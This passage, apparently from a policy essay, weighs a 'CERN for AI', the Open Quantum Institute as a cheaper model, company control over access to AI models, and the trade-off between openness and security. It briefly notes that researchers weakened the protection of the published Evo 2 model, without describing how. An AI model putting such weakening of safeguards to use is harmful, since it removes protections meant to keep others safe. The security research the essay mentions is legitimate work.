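In AI, the two rules would conflict. If a shared laboratory built a powerful general model and published it, any army could download it. If the laboratory withheld the model to prevent this, it would break the promise to publish, and the members would have to agree on who could use the model and for what. This would repeat the argument about export licences, with the laboratory's council deciding instead of the licensing office.

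Money is another difficulty. CERN spends roughly 1.4 billion Swiss francs a year, while a single AI data centre of the largest kind costs tens of billions of dollars. Physicists have used the tunnel of CERN's main collider since 1989, but AI chips go out of date within a few years. CERN also has no commercial rival, whereas a shared AI laboratory would compete for engineers with companies that can pay much more, and some of its members would be trying to help their own companies win.

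In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a plan for very large data centres, partly financed by the EU, to a CERN for AI, but these centres would serve European companies as well as researchers. Sharing the cost is sensible, but a programme meant to make Europe more competitive has no obvious reason to give a university in Peru the same access as one in Paris.

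CERN hosts a cheaper model, the Open Quantum Institute, which GESDA designed and which began a three-year pilot there in March 2024. The institute helps researchers, including those in poorer countries, use quantum computers to work on problems such as health and food supply. Companies that own the computers provide time on them over the internet, and the institute provides training. The computers don't have to cross borders, which helps because several governments introduced export controls on advanced quantum computers in 2024.

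A similar office for AI could match research projects with spare computing time and check what the researchers intended to do. Donated time would be harder to get because paying customers are waiting for AI chips, whereas quantum computers still have few practical uses, so a company gives up little by lending one. Governments would probably have to buy the AI computing time, and a company could still withdraw when demand rose. The institute also gives researchers no power over the export rules that determine who can own the machines.

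A CERN for AI has the best chance of copying its namesake if it avoids competing to build the most powerful general model. It could make models for neglected languages, crop diseases or drug-resistant infections, and develop public safety tests for other models. Most of that work could be published, a few thousand chips might be enough, and companies would have less reason to object. An army could retrain a published crop model to recognise lorries, but it can already do that with many other models. Farmers in poor countries would gain more, because they often have no model that recognises their crops.

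### When companies hold the keys

In the older dispute over transfers, a government refused the sale, and the buyer's government could raise the refusal with other members of the BWC in Geneva. With AI, a company often decides who gets access. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, according to the Panel. Article X binds states but not companies such as OpenAI, so a laboratory that loses its account may be able to complain only to the company itself.

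The argument over sharing has also changed because a developer can copy an AI model for almost nothing, whereas a manufacturer has to build each additional fermenter. Scarcity is therefore a poor excuse for refusing to share the model file. But the recipient can copy the file just as cheaply, so the supplier can never take it back. If the model stays on the company's own servers, the supplier can withdraw access at any time. That should reassure exporters, who have long complained that transfers are irreversible, but it worries the countries that depend on those suppliers.

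Developing countries can fairly object that they asked for more than an account that a foreign company can close. The Panel similarly warns that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. But owning the hardware does not solve this by itself. A ministry without reliable electricity or maintenance staff would be better off renting computing capacity under a good contract than owning chips.

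Advocates of open science think that concentration also harms research. GESDA argues that private ownership of data can shut out useful collaborators, and that when a few large organisations dominate research, it becomes more fragile because everyone shares their weaknesses. Black and colleagues' work on Evo 2 supports both the case for openness and the security case. As outsiders, they could test the model's protection only because the Arc Institute had published the model, but anyone else could have weakened the protection in the same way.

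Security officials answer that finding a weakness helps little when nobody can repair the copies people have downloaded. They also cite rivalry with China. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. Whatever its merits against China, this argument is a weak reason to delay chips for a Brazilian hospital. Officials who use both arguments should say which one applies to each refusal, because a hospital can offer to admit inspectors but cannot do anything about the rivalry.

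Developers argue, correctly, that they know their models best and can act faster than a treaty body. The early cyber releases would probably have taken much longer if governments had needed to agree on a list of users first. But companies also profit from keeping a model closed, and, as the Panel points out, they set the danger thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. A developer could reduce some of the suspicion this creates by publishing figures on refusals and delays by country, as exporters could for licences, and by letting an outside reviewer hear appeals. The Bolivian hospital could then appeal a refusal, though it might still be turned down.
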